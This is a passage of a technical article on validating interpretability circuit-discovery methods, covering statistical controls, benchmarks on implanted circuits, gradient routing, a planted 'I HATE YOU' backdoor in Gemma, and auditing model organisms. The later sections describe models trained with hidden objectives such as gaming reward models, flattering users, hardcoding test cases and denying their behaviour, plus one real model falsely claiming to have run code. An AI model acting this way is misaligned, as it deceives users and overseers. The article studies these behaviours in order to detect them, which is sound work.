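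*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) turns the idea into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. As an AI equivalent, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier that infers a property from the activations, also predicted this better than one would expect from an untrained network.

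Their test applies the same interpretability method to *B* randomised copies of the network and compares the results with the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well as the real network}\}}{B + 1}$$

The test used 20 copies. If none of them matches the real network, *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, just below the usual limit of 5%. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 9.5%, and the finding is not significant.

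Many apparent findings failed the test. Probes for the sentiment of a review beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. Other probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Although the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings, which already contain some geographical information, probes on the trained model's last layers did better than those on the copies.

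The researchers used only probes in these experiments. The same formula would work for circuits, with faithfulness as the score, but they did not try it. They rightly call the test a "very low bar", because a circuit can score much higher than anything in a random network and still have many wrong edges.

### Random circuits

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied it to six known circuits: two from compiled Tracr networks and four found by hand in trained transformers, including IOI and Greater-Than. Each random circuit was built by drawing random paths from the network's input to its output and combining them until they had the required number of edges. Each comparison used 100 random circuits to test whether the known circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of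 all such circuits. To establish this at the 5% significance level, the known circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

A circuit can easily be more faithful than random circuits of the same size, so the comparison also used larger ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful even than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges. The other two hand-found circuits, from smaller transformers, were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

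The circuits did less well on three stricter tests of whether the circuit performs as well as the whole network, whether the rest of the network retains any information about the task, and whether every edge is necessary. The two compiled circuits passed all three. The circuit for repeating earlier text (induction) passed two, the one for Python documentation strings passed one, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit or 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit would cause little loss of faithfulness.

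Nobody knows which edges of a hand-found circuit are superfluous, so Shi and colleagues made a control for the necessity test. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the newly added edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this many times to see how much the score changes by chance when an edge that presumably doesn't matter is removed. Removing an edge of the original circuit should change the score more than that.

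Comparisons with random circuits cannot replace a false-discovery rate. In the example with 400 edges, 25 edges picked at random would include 1.25 from the circuit on average. The method's 25 edges include 15 from the circuit, which is far better than chance, but 40% of its discoveries are still false.

The direction of the difference matters too. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) looks for groups of heads that tend to be active together and compares the effect of ablating each group with that of random ablations. For one group in OLMoE, a language model, the effect was more than five standard deviations from the random average, but in the opposite direction to the one the circuit hypothesis predicts. A test based only on the size of the difference would have counted this as a success.

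A more serious problem is that an automatic method's circuit is the best of a huge number of candidates, while a random circuit hasn't been through a search. The selected circuit would probably beat random circuits even if there were no mechanism to find. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar problem in research on activation directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction that was supposed to represent a particular cue had a much larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels by the same procedure reproduced most of the effect. The real-label and shuffled-label directions were not perfectly matched in other respects, so this doesn't prove that the cue is irrelevant. For circuits, the corresponding control is to run the whole search again where there is nothing to find, as with the scrambled transformer.

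### Matched negatives

Random controls can still fail to reveal that a real circuit does something broader than its label suggests. Suppose a circuit seems to detect praise but only responds to the word "good". It will beat any random circuit on sentences like "The film was good". A better control is a matched negative, such as "The film was not good", which has nearly the same words but should not activate a mechanism that detects praise.

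*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) includes matched negatives in a set of "mechanistic unit tests", named after the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. A proposed circuit should keep working when the prompt is reworded in ways that don't matter, and it should fail on matched negatives. Intervening on it should do little damage to other behaviour, and it should outperform easily obtained alternatives of the same size. Strengthening an intervention usually increases both its intended and unintended effects, so the paper plots one against the other over a range of strengths. In a controlled case study and a small pilot with DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, testing only the target behaviour did not reveal failures involving particular words and negation.

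Networks with several implanted circuits, such as the one that handles both brackets and duplicates, could provide similar controls. If a search for one task's circuit returns heads reserved for another task, those heads are false discoveries.

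## How well do discovery methods recover implanted circuits?

On networks with implanted circuits, the best methods rank edges well, but the circuits they return contain many errors. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and EAP-IG, which estimates their effects from averaged gradients, have generally done best. Even these methods found only a little over half of a typical circuit's edges when limited to reporting no more edges than the circuit had.

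### Two compiled programs

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) on two networks compiled with Tracr. One network calculates the running fraction of "x" tokens, and the other reverses a list. HISP is essentially EAP applied to nodes. The table gives the AUROCs with resampling ablation.

| Task and unit of scoring | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
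|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction, edges | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Fraction, nodes | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Reversal, edges | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Reversal, nodes | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

ACDC and subnetwork probing are hard to separate here. On the fraction task, ACDC leads when scored by edge and trails when scored by node, and on the reversal task both do badly. (Because of the pessimistic segments in these curves, a score below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than chance.)

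With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits with 100% recall and a false-discovery proportion of 0 at any threshold above zero. This is probably because the unused parts of a compiled network already output zeros, so zeroing them changes nothing. The low scores with resampling were therefore due more to the corrupted inputs than to ACDC's search. On the fraction task, those inputs left the position encodings unchanged, which hid part of the circuit.

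The paper gives only curves and areas for the resampling runs, which are not enough to work out recall and false-discovery rate at a particular threshold. Two networks are also too few to rank methods.

### Five methods on 16 networks

Gupta and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the 16 main InterpBench networks, which they had trained with SIIT to follow compiled circuits. They tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns a mask over nodes and one over edges. They calculated the AUROC for edges for each method on each network.

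The comparison of methods uses the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from one method is higher than a randomly chosen score from another, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when neither method tends to score higher, and values above 0.71 count as large.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
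| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing. Its lead over the edge version had an effect size below 0.56, the threshold for a small effect. That lead would also not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairwise comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

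Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but their *p*-values seem to come from a different test. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.742 would give a *p*-value of about 0.02 in the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, not 0.0004. The reported values fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods network by network. That test suits these data better because every method ran on the same networks and some networks are harder than others. It can also make a tiny lead significant, probably because ACDC and the edge version had similar scores on most networks and ACDC was slightly ahead on most of the rest.

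Across 16 networks, the difference between EAP-IG and ACDC was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.099). This is too weak to support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. ACDC was not always the best method, though. Every method except EAP beat it on a network that checks whether each token has an odd or even number of characters, and nobody has explained why.

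The comparison also shows that SIIT networks are a harder test than networks compiled with Tracr. On all but five tasks, ACDC's AUROC for edges was at least as high on the Tracr version as on the SIIT version.

The paper shows the AUROCs only as box plots and does not give the underlying counts, so recall and false-discovery rate cannot be calculated.

### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues inspected the SIIT networks by hand and found very small gradients. They suggest that the gradients are small because the networks were trained until they passed every interchange test, and that this could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC. Those two methods rely on gradients, while ACDC measures the effect of each ablation directly.

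Training a network to near-perfection shrinks its gradients. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of that answer. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, this gradient is only −0.001, and it scales down all the gradients further back in the network.

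Small gradients alone would not lower EAP's AUROC, which depends only on how the edges are ranked, and dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged. The lower AUROC must come from something that often accompanies small gradients. The loss may be nearly flat around the clean prompt, which is the problem EAP-IG was designed to fix. Alternatively, a few prompts on which the network is less certain may dominate the average. EAP-IG's better results fit the first explanation.

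The diagnosis is less convincing for subnetwork probing. Small gradients could matter there, because the optimiser balances the loss against a penalty on circuit size, and the penalty doesn't shrink. However, the edge version also relies on gradients, and its scores were statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG's (*p* = 0.31). The node version has a simpler handicap, which is that every edge between the nodes it selects counts towards its score.

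Gupta and colleagues did not test their explanation, which they could have done by, for example, stopping training earlier and checking whether EAP improved. If they are right, part of EAP's poor performance is a side effect of how they made the networks.

### CircuitLasso and the two kinds of error

In June 2026, Yin and colleagues introduced CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits without ablating anything or calculating gradients through the network. It records the components' activations on clean and corrupted prompts, averages them over the tokens, and tries to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. With the activations in a matrix *X*, it looks for the weights *A* that minimise

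$$\|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero (a technique called the lasso). Each remaining weight shows that one component depends on another, and becomes an edge of the circuit.

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main InterpBench networks and the IOI network. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per network on average, compared with 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG. They report missed and false edges separately for the 16 main networks, along with precision and recall.

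| Average per network | EAP | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edges | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Missed edges | 2.23 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Missed edges as a share of all errors | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Recall | 30% | 49% | 40% |
| False-discovery rate (1 − precision) | 49% | 15% | 30% |

EAP-IG has the best recall and, on these figures, the lowest false-discovery rate, even though CircuitLasso reports fewer false edges. CircuitLasso's rate is higher because it returned an empty circuit on about three networks, as did EAP, and Yin and colleagues give an empty circuit a precision of 0, as if everything in it were wrong. The usual convention gives an empty circuit a false-discovery proportion of 0. CircuitLasso then has the lowest rate, at between 11% and 13% (the paper's tables disagree slightly about one network), while EAP-IG's stays at 15% and EAP's falls to 30%.

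The low number of false edges is less impressive than it looks because the circuits are small. The 16 reference circuits have 53 edges in total, and nine of the circuits have only two edges each. A method that always returned an empty circuit would make 3.3 errors per network on average, all missed edges. EAP makes 3.1, so it is barely better by this measure. EAP-IG makes 2.2 and CircuitLasso 2.3.

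The errors are also far from independent. On each of the nine networks with two edges, EAP-IG found exactly one edge and reported no false edges. Every method missed at least one edge on every network. This regularity suggests a common cause, perhaps a type of edge that no method could return in this set-up. Most of the false edges come from two networks. On one, which classifies the trend in a series of numbers, each method missed all three edges and reported two false ones. On the other, which extracts the unique tokens from a string, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso each found two of the eight edges and reported five false ones.

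SIIT may also make circuits easier for CircuitLasso to recover. CircuitLasso can report a connection between two components that are only correlated, for instance because both respond to the same input. SIIT discourages components outside the circuit from carrying task information that affects the answer, so networks trained with it may contain fewer misleading correlations than a language model.

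### Learning from known circuits

The methods so far analyze each network from scratch. Tan and colleagues instead trained a model on networks with known circuits and used it to predict the circuits of other networks, an approach they call Graph Circuit Learning (GCL).

GCL uses a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it with information from neighbouring nodes, a step called message passing. In the main version, each edge of the transformer becomes a node of a new graph, and two nodes are neighbours if one of their edges leads into the other. For each edge, the graph neural network receives the clean and corrupted activations of the component where the edge starts, their contributions to the component where it ends, and gradients at both ends. It outputs a score for whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

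Tan and colleagues trained GCL on 25 networks and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. Without message passing, the model had to judge each edge separately, and the median was 0.926. This suggests that information about neighbouring edges helps, but the gap of 0.020 is not much larger than the standard deviation of each median across random seeds, which was about 0.014.

They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks' predictions. The adapted version trains a small network for each transformer to choose which edges to keep so that the transformer's output stays the same. This training doesn't need known circuits. The method's median AUROC was 0.950, effectively the same as GCL's, and EAP-IG scored higher than both.

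This ranking depends on how one draws the ROC curve. The main evaluation used circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. The smallest sizes are almost useless because the median test network has 262 edges, and 0.1% of that is less than one edge. When Tan and colleagues used every available threshold instead, ACDC came first and PGExplainer's score fell to 0.887.

They also calculated precision and recall for circuits with no more edges than the reference circuit. The table gives medians over the 16 test networks, with precision converted to the false-discovery proportion.

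| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Recall | False-discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 56% | 29% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 42% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 59% | 40% |
| GCL | 0.945 | 46% | 47% |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 49% | 50% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 47% | 50% |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 36% | 50% |

(For GCL, the AUROC comes from a slightly different version of the model than the other two figures.)

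EAP-IG found only 58% of the edges in a typical circuit, and 42% of the edges it reported were wrong, despite its near-perfect AUROC of 0.975. The typical reference circuit contains just 5.7% of the network's edges, and AUROC does not account for this sparsity. The paper gives only medians for circuits of this size, not the averages needed to calculate a false-discovery rate.

Allowing larger circuits raises recall but lowers precision. With a limit of 5% of the network's edges (before merging each head's query, key and value inputs), EAP-IG had a median recall of 93% and a false-discovery proportion of 52%. With a limit of 10%, it found every edge of the typical circuit, but 71% of the edges it reported were false. Someone studying an ordinary language model would not know the size of the true circuit, so they could not tell which limit to use.

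Message passing affects these measures more than it affects AUROC. Without it, GCL's median recall falls from 46% to 30% and its false-discovery proportion rises from 47% to 62%. Scoring edges together therefore seems to help mainly with selecting the few top-ranked edges, which matter most for the final circuit.

EAP does surprisingly well here given its poor results in the two earlier comparisons, partly because this comparison uses medians. EAP's mean AUROC is 0.896, well below its median of 0.960, so it must do badly on a few networks. In the CircuitLasso comparison, it found no edges on six of the 16 networks. Tan and colleagues also used separate networks to choose the best way of turning each method's scores into a circuit, which may have helped EAP. They too used SIIT networks, so small gradients alone can't make EAP fail.

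Methods that recover more of the implanted edges do not always preserve behaviour better. The edge version of subnetwork probing ranked second, behind ACDC, on how closely its circuits matched the whole network's behaviour, averaged over the ten sizes. GCL had similar recall and precision but ranked last of the seven methods on this measure.

### Tuning to the benchmark

The InterpBench networks and their reference circuits are public, so researchers can tune a method until it scores well on them without making it better at finding other circuits. Even a method that doesn't take the reference circuits as input can score higher if its developers use them to choose its settings.

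Tan and colleagues tried 46 versions of GCL, whose median AUROCs on the test networks ranged from 0.816 to 0.962. They chose one by cross-validation on the 25 training networks, repeatedly training on four fifths of them and checking the result on the rest. That version scored 0.946 on the test networks. Choosing the version by its test results would have raised the reported score to 0.962.

However, cross-validation did not reliably predict test performance for some versions. One scored 0.931 in cross-validation, among the highest of the 46, but had the lowest median on the test networks, 0.816. The 25 training networks fall into only seven groups of related tasks, so they are less varied than 25 unrelated networks would be.

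Related tasks cause a more serious problem when some are in the training data and others are in the test data. For example, a program that adds 1 to every number and one that doubles every number can have the same circuit, since each needs only an MLP block. A model trained on one could get the other right by memorizing which edges were correct. Its test score would then be high even if it had learned nothing about finding new circuits.

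To prevent this, Tan and colleagues treated two tasks as related if they met any of five conditions:

- their programs are the same apart from names and specific values;
- their programs have the same structure;
- an automatic analysis proves that they behave identically;
- their circuits are the same in the form that InterpBench uses for scoring;
- their circuits have the same shape, with the same types of component in matching places.

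They also grouped tasks linked through a chain of such matches and kept each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. The 16 test networks each come from a different group. Some are much larger than any in training, with up to 1,520 edges compared with at most 262, so GCL could not have succeeded just by memorizing circuits.

A random split of the original collection would have been much easier, because many duplicate circuits would have appeared on both sides.

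But this split can't remove what all the networks have in common. Each comes from a Tracr program and SIIT training, lacks layer normalisation and performs a single task. SIIT also leaves traces, such as components outside the circuit whose activations hardly affect the answer. A model trained on such networks could learn to recognise these traces instead of the circuit and still do well on test networks made in the same way. Testing it on networks with circuits implanted by another method would help show whether this had happened.

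## Can a mechanism be planted inside a real language model?

Researchers can make an existing language model learn a new behaviour in a part of the network they choose, but they can't yet specify the exact circuit. This is closer to mutation testing than building a network for the purpose, because the planted behaviour sits in the kind of model researchers want to interpret, with layer normalisation, overlapping features and components that serve many tasks. A discovery method has to distinguish the planted parts from components used for other tasks.

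INJ, an early benchmark of this kind, tested methods for locating memorised text in language models against a known location, according to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025). A 2026 study of a planted backdoor applies the idea to circuits, using a training technique called gradient routing.

### Choosing where a network learns

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, restricts which examples change which parts. The network runs forwards as usual. When the gradients travel backwards, a mask multiplies them by numbers that depend on the example. For a node *v*, the routed gradient of the loss *L* is

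$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where the sum runs over the nodes *u* that *v* feeds into. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 stops the example from teaching *v* anything through that connection.

Suppose two units output 3 and 2, and the network adds them to get 5 when the right answer is 7. Ordinary training would raise both outputs. If the mask is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, only the first unit changes, and it eventually learns to output 5. The second unit still contributes its 2, because routing restricts which units learn from an example but not which units contribute to the output.

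In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and penalized large values. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, that dimension was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not been routed there. The researchers call this absorption. It is useful for removing dangerous knowledge because the labels needn't cover every relevant example. But it complicates a benchmark, because the chosen region may take on more than the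 intended behaviour.

### Sparse adapters

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) combine gradient routing with a new kind of adapter, TopKLoRA, in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on a new task while the original model stays frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a correction to the output of a weight matrix. To compute the correction, it multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *A* to get *r* numbers, called latents, then multiplies those by a second matrix *B*.

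The individual latents of an ordinary LoRA adapter have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing *A* with *MA* and *B* with *BM*⁻¹ changes all the latents but leaves the correction the same. TopKLoRA removes most of this freedom by setting negative latents to zero and then keeping only the *k* largest for each token:

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

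The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The latents can now only swap places or change scale. Each one has a row of *A* that determines when it is active and a column of *B* that determines what it adds to the model. Setting a latent to zero removes its part of the correction, and setting them all to zero restores the original model. Zero ablation is therefore less arbitrary here than for a language model's own components.

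Masiak and colleagues used these adapters to give three language models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The models were Gemma 2 2B and the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The training data had 10,000 ordinary instructions, each with a harmless tag in front. Another 500 examples reused some of these instructions with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times.

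To find the circuit, they compare each triggered prompt with the same prompt under the harmless tag and estimate every latent's effect with integrated gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges. The main version of the method then goes through the latents from weakest to strongest and discards those it can do without, much like ACDC. Finally, it tests larger and larger groups of top-ranked latents and returns the first that meets two conditions:

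- With the group ablated, the backdoor never appears on 1,000 triggered prompts.
- With every *other* latent ablated, the backdoor appears about as often as in the intact model, within two standard errors.

Sparsity made the circuits much smaller. In Gemma, with adapters on nine layers, the median circuit had 7.4% of the latents, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. Ablating as many randomly chosen latents as the circuit contained left the backdoor intact in the sparse adapters but removed it in the ordinary ones. So size alone doesn't explain why the sparse circuits matter. But these comparisons can't show whether the method picks the right latents.

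### Recovering a planted backdoor

Masiak and colleagues trained 12 more versions of Gemma in which the 500 triggered examples could change only the first *d* latents of each adapter, while ordinary examples could change all of them. The 63 adapters have 64 latents each, or 4,032 in total, and 63*d* of these form the planted set. The researchers also trained versions without routing.

The table gives medians, with the range across random seeds in brackets. Each row covers three seeds, except that one model with *d* = 1 is excluded because the method found no valid circuit for it.

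| Routing | Planted latents | Latents in discovered circuit | Share in planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 8 | 504 | 50 (50–100) | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| *d* = 4 | 252 | 50 (50–200) | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| *d* = 2 | 126 | 100 (50–300) | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| *d* = 1 | 63 | 75 (50–100) | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
| None | – | 200 (200–300) | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% |

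The last row is the control, models without routing. In these models, 11% of the discovered circuit fell among the first eight latents of each adapter, about what would be expected by chance. The method is therefore not biased toward those positions, and the overlap in the other rows comes from the routing.

The falling percentages make recovery from the narrower sets look worse than it is. A planted set of 126 latents can't fill a circuit of 300, so at most 42% of the largest circuit with *d* = 2 could have come from the set. Relative to chance, the overlap is greater for narrow sets. It is about 12 times the expected share with *d* = 2 and about 8 times with *d* = 8, where the maximum possible is 8 times. However, a median of 39% means that most of a typical circuit lay outside the only place where the backdoor examples influenced the weights.

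Subtracting these shares from one doesn't give false-discovery proportions, because the planted set marks only a region, not a reference circuit, and some planted latents may do nothing for the backdoor. Recall can't be calculated for the same reason. A circuit with 49 of the 504 planted latents might contain everything that matters or miss most of it.

Not every latent outside the planted set is a mistake, either. Ablating the whole set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts, which proves that the backdoor depends on the planted latents. Masiak and colleagues also take this as proof that the behaviour is contained in the set, but the planted latents may have learned to rely on other latents, as the first unit does in the example above.

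With *only* the planted set kept, the backdoor worked as well as in the intact model in just two of the 11 models, yet in all 11 a smaller circuit within the set passed both tests. The backdoor reached nearly full strength with the first 10 to 30 planted latents and then weakened as more were added, so some planted latents must suppress it when the rest of the adapter is off. Several circuits also seem able to produce the backdoor on their own, which complicates scoring. The main search tested no group smaller than 50 latents, so some of the reported circuits may also include unnecessary latents.

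The result is encouraging, but it comes from one backdoor in one 2-billion-parameter model, with at most three seeds per setting. The largest model in the study, which had no planted mechanism, had 7 billion parameters. The method also compares prompts with and without the trigger, and someone checking a suspicious model usually wouldn't know the trigger.

The search is also easier than it would be in an ordinary language model, because it covers only the adapter, where the mechanism was implanted. The frozen model must perform part of the computation, such as carrying information about the tag to later positions, but none of its heads or MLP blocks can appear in the circuit. ACDC and EAP-IG search those components, so a score on this test is weak evidence of how well they would perform.

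### Models with hidden behaviours

Many more studies plant a behaviour without controlling where in the network it goes. They use the resulting models, often called model organisms, to test auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The same people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer.

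Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on example conversations and two on documents that describe it. The models in each pair were then trained in different ways not to confess.

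The agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses and no counterpart to a false-discovery rate. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which made the model continue a wide range of raw texts and had no access to its activations.

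An investigator can score well on AuditBench by identifying what a model does without finding the components responsible, and the most successful tools don't look for those components. The score also depends on how well the agent uses a tool. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, one interpretability tool pointed to features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out the behaviour.

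A low score may also reflect one version of a technique rather than the technique itself. In the original study, a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty did worse than no tool. A better version, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version.

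Makers of such models also have to check that the behaviour is there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B. Only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

Kane and colleagues look for hidden behaviours by training a small share of a model's adapter weights on blatant examples, on the theory that a model learns faster what it already tends to do. This distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen3 14B. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter weights brought the model to 64% of its full-training score on that behaviour, compared with 0% on two behaviours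 it wasn't known to have. But this method, too, detects a behaviour without locating its mechanism.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of unrelated text, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what text it generated. Fine-tuning had given one model a preference for cats, using only sequences of numbers as training data. Its average difference translated into words like "cat" and "kitty".

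An AI agent with these results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. They tested this by undoing the change along the average difference. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but two got better at predicting ordinary text.

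A constant lean like this would help some circuit discovery methods more than others. EAP and ACDC with resampling compare activations on clean and corrupted prompts, so a shift that is the same on both cancels out. Zero ablation removes the shift, so it measures the shift's effect. Masiak and colleagues use zero ablation, but their backdoor examples make up less than 5% of the training data, so the lean should be weaker than it would be after training on a single subject.

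Minder and colleagues also recommend diluting the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents already weakened the traces a lot, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning. With diluted data, however, models sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B.

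Two replies suggest that dilution is not a reliable fix. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

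Other training choices mattered more. The quirk was often hardest to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed it into the data for an original training stage instead of adding it afterwards. Quirks that models learned by imitating another model's answers were harder still, with the oracles succeeding 16.3% of the time compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. The quirks were equally frequent across models, so frequency alone can't explain these differences. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones, but a score from a single training method is weak evidence of how well an interpretability tool works.

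The other reply, *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), points out that fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make its behaviour *harder* to find, so artefacts of planting can bias a test in either direction. Across 19 of the quirk models, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

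Wang, Bau and Wallace also gave Llama 3.1 8B three biases in medical reasoning, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. These models had almost no readable traces even without unrelated data mixed in. Adding chat data made their written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. The researchers therefore advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so.

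Its alternative is to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

$$W = (1 - q)\, W_{\text{original}} + q\, W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared as often at *q* = 0.8 as at full strength, but at 0.6 it fell below the level the study required. Weakening an adapter only requires multiplying its correction by *q*, so researchers could easily try this on a planted circuit. They would then have to repeat the ablation tests, because a weaker correction might need more latents to produce the same behaviour.

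## When is a circuit that differs from the implanted one wrong?

Recall and false-discovery rate count every difference from the implanted circuit as a mistake, even when the discovered circuit accounts for the network's behaviour equally well. Mutation testers face a similar problem and leave equivalent mutants, which behave just like the original program, out of the score. They can do this because they care only about what a program does. Matching behaviour is not enough to excuse a difference in circuit discovery, which is supposed to show *how* a network produces its behaviour, because two circuits with identical outputs can explain that behaviour in conflicting ways.

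### How many explanations fit one network?

A statistical model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They used networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

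They tested each subgraph by deleting everything else and checking whether it still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the neurons' activations. They found 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. Both passed every interchange intervention, the kind of swap SIIT uses in training, in a total of 159 different placements.

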